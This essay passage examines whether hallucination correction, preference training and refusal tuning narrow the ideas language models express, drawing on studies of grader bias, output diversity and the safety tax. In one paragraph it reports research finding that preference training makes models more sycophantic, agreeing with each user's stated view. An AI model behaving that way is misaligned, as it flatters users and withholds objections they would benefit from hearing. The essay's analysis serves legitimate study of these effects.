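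Researchers then make some of the proteins and test them. The review reports that 62 of the first 129 designs dissolved properly and had the predicted kind of structure. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, determined the crystal structures of seven designs, which very closely matched the computer models. Software can also reject many designs before anyone makes them. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, about 21,000 of roughly 28,000 designs passed checks that predict whether a protein will fold.

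More than half of the first 129 protein designs failed, but the designers avoided making false claims by treating each design as a proposal until they had tested it. A chatbot can similarly offer a hypothesis with a 20 percent chance of being right without asserting it. Training a chatbot not to invent citations wouldn't interfere with this kind of search. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* proposes a similar division of labour for language models, in which one part of a system speculates freely and another criticises the results.

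### When a grader treats disagreement as error

When developers correct hallucinations, the premise that the suppressor acts because of the ideas in the content is normally false. A developer who trains a model not to invent trials would object just as much to a fake trial that supported the acid theory.

This defence fails if the grader marks answers wrong for departing from the accepted view. Suppose a grader in 1984 took 3 points from any answer that mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, however carefully the model qualified it. The model would then score higher by saying "I don't know", even if it had excellent evidence for the bacterial theory and thought it 90 percent likely. It would learn the grader's view and stop mentioning any other.

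Graders do make many mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested several language models on answers that people had already checked against a source. When Claude 4 Sonnet flagged an answer to a question as a hallucination, the human reviewers had agreed only 37 percent of the time, and for GPT-4o the figure was 32 percent. Yu and colleagues also trained a grader for the job, and 71 percent of its flags on such answers were correct. A developer who used a grader that wasn't trained for the job could teach a model to avoid a lot of good text. But these graders were checking answers against a document, so their mistakes don't show a bias against unpopular ideas.

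A developer could test for that bias by giving the grader both orthodox and unorthodox answers, some with real sources and some with invented ones:

| Answer given to the grader | If it checks the evidence | If it treats disagreement as error |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted theory, real sources | Passes | Passes |
| Accepted theory, invented trial | Flags | May pass |
| Minority theory, labelled as such, real sources | Passes | Flags |
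| Minority theory, invented trial | Flags | Flags |

The second and third rows are the informative ones. A grader that is just too strict would also flag the third answer, but it would flag many orthodox answers with real sources as well. The test needs questions from many fields. Specialists on both sides of each dispute should check the sources, because a developer who shares the grader's opinions may not notice the bias.

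The developer should also compare the model before and after training. Researchers could ask both versions whether a minority theory is true, what the best evidence for it is, and which unlikely explanations deserve testing. They could also ask for a story in which the theory is correct. Good training would reduce invented sources and overconfident assertions without making the model present evidence, suggest unlikely explanations, or write such stories less often or less well. If the trained model also stops mentioning minority theories, the grader may be the cause, but preference training can also narrow a model's answers, so the developer would need to repeat the training with a corrected grader. None of these experiments included such a comparison.

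As with refusals, losing hypotheses by accident is a mistake. But a developer is suppressing an idea on purpose if it knows that its grader accepts fake trials for the acid theory and rejects evidence from Marshall and Warren's real patients, and keeps using the grader because it prefers the orthodox answer.

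## Whether tuning narrows the range of answers

Preference training teaches a model to write answers that people rate highly. It can make uncommon answers rarer, so that the model mentions fewer ideas than before, even if no rule forbids those answers and the developer has corrected every biased grader.

Suppose a user asks a model for the main reason the western Roman Empire fell. Before preference training, its answer is invasions 60 percent of the time, economic decline 30 percent, and plague and a changing climate 10 percent. Historians have defended all three explanations. After training, the model may rarely mention plague, although nobody at the company has an opinion about that explanation.

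### How small preferences grow

A language model trained only to please the reward model, the program that predicts raters' rankings, might write any odd text that happened to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model, and training maximises:

average reward − β × distance from the old model

The distance is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. β sets how strongly tuning keeps the new model close to the old one.

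At the best possible compromise, moving a little probability from answer B to answer A can't improve the total. The move gains the difference between their rewards. It costs β times the difference in how far the logarithms of their probabilities have already shifted. Setting the gain equal to the cost for every pair of answers gives the optimum:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

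The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula in this form. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) also uses it, but its β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value means a weaker tie.

The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the old model gives two answers equally often, and 55 percent of raters prefer answer A. Under the usual model of such ratings, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. The new model then gives answer A this often:

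| β | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' disagreement, but with β at 0.05 it gives the answer preferred by a narrow majority almost every time. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the optimum, but the example shows how a minority view can almost disappear even when nearly half the raters prefer it.

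Researchers disagree about which part of the method causes the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues cite work that attributes it to training with a tie to the old model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes it and that the tie only limits it. The table fits the second account, since the answers become more lopsided as the tie gets weaker.

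*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the formula never reduces a possible answer's probability to zero, and concludes that the tie prevents "mode collapse", in which a model settles on a few answers. That is true only in a strict sense, because a user who asks once will almost certainly not see an answer with a probability of one in a million.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

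Raters can also favour common answers without noticing. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text "typicality bias".

To test whether raters favor familiar text, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct and had also rated how helpful each was. The researchers then measured how probable each answer was under a base model, as a stand-in for how familiar it would seem. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated weight of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

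Zhang and colleagues add the bias to the reward as α times the logarithm of the old probability. In the formula for the optimum, this multiplies the old probability by itself raised to the power α/β. For answers of equal quality, the result is:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β)

The power is above 1 whenever raters have any bias towards the familiar. If α equals β, it is 2, and the three explanations for the fall of Rome change as follows:

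| Explanation | Before | Squared | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasions | 60% | 0.36 | 78% |
| Economic decline | 30% | 0.09 | 20% |
| Plague and climate | 10% | 0.01 | 2% |

The squares add up to 0.46, so dividing each one by 0.46 gives the final percentages. The share of users who read about plague falls from one in ten to about one in 46. The raters found the other explanations slightly more familiar, but didn't think the plague explanation was worse.

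The measured α can't go directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from probabilities per token and from people's ratings, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer and the scores of a particular reward model. Their data are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't show how high the power is in any commercial model.

Replacing human raters with models may not help, because models also give higher ratings to text they can easily predict. This could create a loop in which each generation of models writes more predictably and then rewards predictable writing more strongly. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing as a judge.

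### Where the variety goes

Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, described a trade-off between variety in a model's answers and its ability to cope with unfamiliar requests. Training on human feedback made answers more alike, both to the same request and across different requests. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reported that alignment also reduces the diversity of concepts.

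West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where predictability is a disadvantage. When asked for random numbers, tuned models picked 7 too often. In some rock-paper-scissors situations, they became almost completely predictable, which lets an opponent win. Their creative writing was pleasant but less original. Models that did better on common tests tended to do worse on these tasks.

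None of this shows which stage of training is responsible. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could look more closely because the developer of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, published copies from every stage. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each request. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety:

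| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before preference training, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Think lost the most at this stage, probably because only two other models had written its examples. Instruct started from that narrowed version of Think and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources.

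Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model's poems. On their scale, variety fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after training on examples and 10.8 percent after preference training. The bias they discovered can directly explain at most part of the loss, because the larger drop came before the model was trained on ratings. It could contribute indirectly if the example answers came from models that had already had preference training.

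Some loss of variety is welcome, since a tuned model that always gets a sum right is less varied than a base model that gives eight different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10 percent of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing mistakes. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83 percent remained, and in mathematics, between 57 and 64 percent did.

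A model that keeps more variety can perform worse. RL-Zero retained 93 percent of the variety on average, but solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think. In creative writing, a model acting as judge chose stories by Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, even though their stories varied almost two-thirds less in meaning.

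Tuning doesn't always narrow the range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the texts they are supposed to imitate, and that training on examples can correct both too little variety and too much.

### The river of time

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that asking several models doesn't restore much of the lost variety, because different models give similar answers. In its best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

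Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and also examined 2,150 answers from the original project. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to:

| Comparison | Newer models | Original project |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The claim about two groups was wrong, because weaving was only one of many uncommon comparisons. But correcting it hardly makes the models look more inventive, since nine out of ten of the original answers used the same river comparison.

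Schaeffer and colleagues' more important criticism concerns the similarity scores. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared it with scores of about 0.1 for answers to unrelated questions. Two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they should score far above 0.1 even if they disagree. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, the typical score was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

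Nobody knows how much of this similarity is specific to models, because neither team had comparable answers from people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Losing the ability to argue the other side

A model that usually mentions rivers can still write about a thief if asked. Dierking and colleagues tested whether this ability survives when training favours one side of a disagreement about values. Each question offered two reasonable choices reflecting opposing values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group. They trained copies of three models towards each side of six such disagreements, then asked them new questions.

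When the researchers expressed no preference, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly every question. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the researchers told them to answer according to the other side's values. The effect spread to subjects that the training hadn't covered. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, though later in training.

When Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of two answers expressed the other side's values, the models often could no longer identify the right one. Refusals accounted for only a small share of these failures.

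The lost ability was easy to restore. The researchers briefly trained versions of Llama 3.1 that had almost entirely lost the ability to follow the other side, teaching them to recognise which answer matched which values. The models' success at recognising and following both sides rose from near zero to over 90 percent, and they mostly kept the favoured side as their default. The two tasks were worded similarly, so part of the recovery may have come from practice with that wording.

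Dierking and colleagues exaggerated the training signal on purpose and don't claim that commercial models have lost this much. Developers normally train a model for many goals at once, which may include helping users argue for views the model doesn't favour. Of these studies, this experiment still comes closest to testing what critics fear, because it measured whether a model can express an opposing view and not just how similar its answers are.

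### Several views in one answer

Most measures of variety compare whole answers with each other, so they can miss variety within an answer. Suppose a base model answers yes to a disputed question half the time and no the other half, without mentioning the opposing case. A tuned model gives the same answer every time but includes the arguments for both sides. These measures would find no variety in the tuned model's answers, even though each user learns more from them.

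*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues that this and the removal of poor answers explain much of the apparent loss. The researchers had a language model sort answers into yes, no, both and neither, which shows whether a single answer contains both sides. In the Roman example, a tuned model that discusses all three explanations would tell every user about plague instead of one in ten.

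Karouzos and colleagues accept that removing poor answers explains part of the loss of variety, and they measured how much. But their method doesn't count several views within one answer as variety. The Think model lost 78 percent of its variety on a set of questions about contested values. Some of that loss may come from answers that each cover more views, but their figures can't show how much.

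*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that models with preference training give more varied answers than other models when only good answers are counted. If so, someone who wants ten usable slogans would do better with a tuned model, even if a base model would produce stranger ones.

A combined answer can still favor one explanation by giving it three paragraphs and dismissing another in half a sentence. It is also little use to a student who wants the strongest case for the plague explanation, though she can ask for that directly.

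Users can often recover variety by changing their request. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers, each with its probability, instead of one. In the poetry test, this kept about 67 percent of the base model's variety after preference training, compared with 24 percent for an ordinary request. They also had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

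| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for every answer.

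Karouzos and colleagues found that stopping Think from reasoning before it answered didn't restore variety. They conclude that developers can't restore it only by changing how people use a finished model. Their experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, because they didn't try asking for a list.

Rewording the prompt has limits too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for metaphors in more adventurous ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. The answers became less alike, and under the strongest wordings the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, though that count is less certain because many of the new answers were too unusual or vague to classify.

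Users who don't know to ask for several answers could still get them if the developer added the request to the system prompt, but people who wanted only one would get longer responses.

### Refusal tuning and reasoning scores

None of these studies of variety compared a model trained to refuse with an otherwise identical model that wasn't, so their results can't support the claim that refusal tuning in particular makes models less inventive. The versions of Olmo and the model that wrote the poems went through ordinary post-training, which mixes many kinds of examples. Dierking and colleagues trained models to prefer certain values, not to decline requests.

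*Safety Tax* (2025) isolates safety training, but it measures reasoning scores, not the variety of answers. The researchers took models that had already learned to reason through hard problems and trained them further on safety examples. Training on one set of direct refusals, called DirectRefusal, made the models less harmful but lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-32B on reasoning tests by 15.16 points and that of another model, LIMO, by 14.64.

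This is a serious loss, but it may depend more on the examples used than on the goal of teaching a model to refuse. The researchers suspected that safety examples closer to a model's own way of writing would do less damage. They also used SafeChain, a safety set written by a related DeepSeek model. It too lowered reasoning scores, and it reduced harmful answers less in DeepSeek-32B than in other models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other attempts to limit the loss. Some use safety examples with shorter reasoning, and others leave the weights that matter most for reasoning unchanged.

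Definitions of the safety tax differ on whether it is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that training on safety data will "inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as whatever drop in reasoning performance follows safety training, which is zero if performance stays the same or improves. The second definition is better because it lets experiments determine whether the loss is avoidable. According to the survey, the methods tried so far have reduced the loss but not removed it.

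The mathematics problems have known answers, so a lower score means the model has become less capable and isn't evidence of suppressed ideas. A weaker reasoner might be worse at working out an unusual hypothesis, but the researchers didn't test that.

A developer could measure how refusals affect the range of a model's answers by training two copies on the same material and teaching only one to refuse certain requests. Researchers would then ask both copies about harmless but disputed subjects, such as the fall of Rome, and count the different explanations each one gives. If the copy taught to refuse gave fewer explanations, the refusal training would have narrowed its answers even on subjects that no rule covers.

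### Fewer phrasings, fewer ideas and less dissent

A model can use fewer phrasings, mention fewer ideas or express less disagreement, and any one of these can change without the others. Critics sometimes overlook this and treat any loss of variety as a loss of dissent.

A tuned model can tell much the same story in many different words. Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of words in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader who sees only a few answers may therefore not notice how little the plots differ.

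The evidence that tuned models mention fewer ideas is stronger, although some of the effect comes from tuned models giving better and fuller answers. But fewer ideas need not mean less dissent. If a model always compares time to a river, its writing is less imaginative, but it isn't leaving out a forbidden opinion.

Training can also remove dissent without much effect on the average scores. Suppose 2 of 100 answers about an economic policy defend an unpopular position. If training removes those two, the other 98 can be as varied as before, and a measure of average similarity will hardly change. Karouzos and colleagues likewise write that they can detect narrowing but can't tell which perspectives a model has lost.

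Tuning can also reduce dissent by making a model more likely to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if raters tend to reward answers that endorse the user's stated view, preference training makes such answers more common. The bias is towards the user's view, whatever it is, so a socialist and a libertarian would each get more agreement. The model's answers could look varied overall while each user met fewer objections.

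A useful test would therefore count the different positions in a model's answers rather than measure how similar the answers are. Researchers could ask the model a disputed question 100 times without stating an opinion, and record which positions appear. They could then ask it for the best case for each missing position, and repeat the question while posing as a user who has already taken a side. This would distinguish a model that seldom volunteers a view from one that can't express it.

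### Narrowing that nobody intended

If censorship requires intent, the developer hasn't censored the plague explanation when its share of answers falls from 10 to 2 percent because raters found it unfamiliar. The developer wanted answers that people like, and would probably be pleased if the model mentioned plague more often.

Structural accounts of censorship, which cover exclusions that no censor imposes, describe this case better. Raters have made an idea hard to find through thousands of small, sincere judgments. No individual rater is responsible, but users are affected whether or not anyone planned the result.

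But Schauer's objection to such broad uses of "censorship" applies here too, since under them the training text that led the base model to blame invasions 60 percent of the time would also count as a censor. The word "narrowing" describes the harm without implying that anyone intended it.

As with skewed training data, narrowing the range of answers becomes censorship if the developer learns of it and lets it continue because it is glad that a particular view is gone. A developer that tolerates the narrowing only because users prefer the resulting answers is inconsiderate, like someone who mows the lawn knowing that the neighbours are talking outside.

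One-sided training can narrow a model's answers in both intended and unintended ways. A developer may deliberately train a model to favour individual freedom by default without meaning to destroy its ability to explain the case for loyalty to a group, which is the greater loss to users. If the repair that Dierking and colleagues tested also works on commercial models, a developer that knows about this loss will have little excuse for not fixing it.

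Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent narrowing during training. The developer chooses how often each view should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from those shares. The best solution is a compromise between the chosen shares and those that ordinary training would produce. For example, if ordinary training would split two views 95 to 5 percent and the target is an even split, weighting the two splits equally gives about 81 and 19 percent. Within each view, answers keep the same relative frequencies as before. In a first test, the method raised the reward on one disagreement about values while moving the model closer to the target on another.

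Someone has to choose the target, and giving every view an equal share of the answers is often wrong. Three respectable explanations for the fall of Rome may each deserve regular mention, but the claim that vaccines contain microchips doesn't deserve a third of the answers about vaccines. Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of targets for later research. A developer that sets a target can no longer call the resulting range of answers an accident, and if it gives a view a share of zero because it dislikes the view, it is narrowing the range intentionally.
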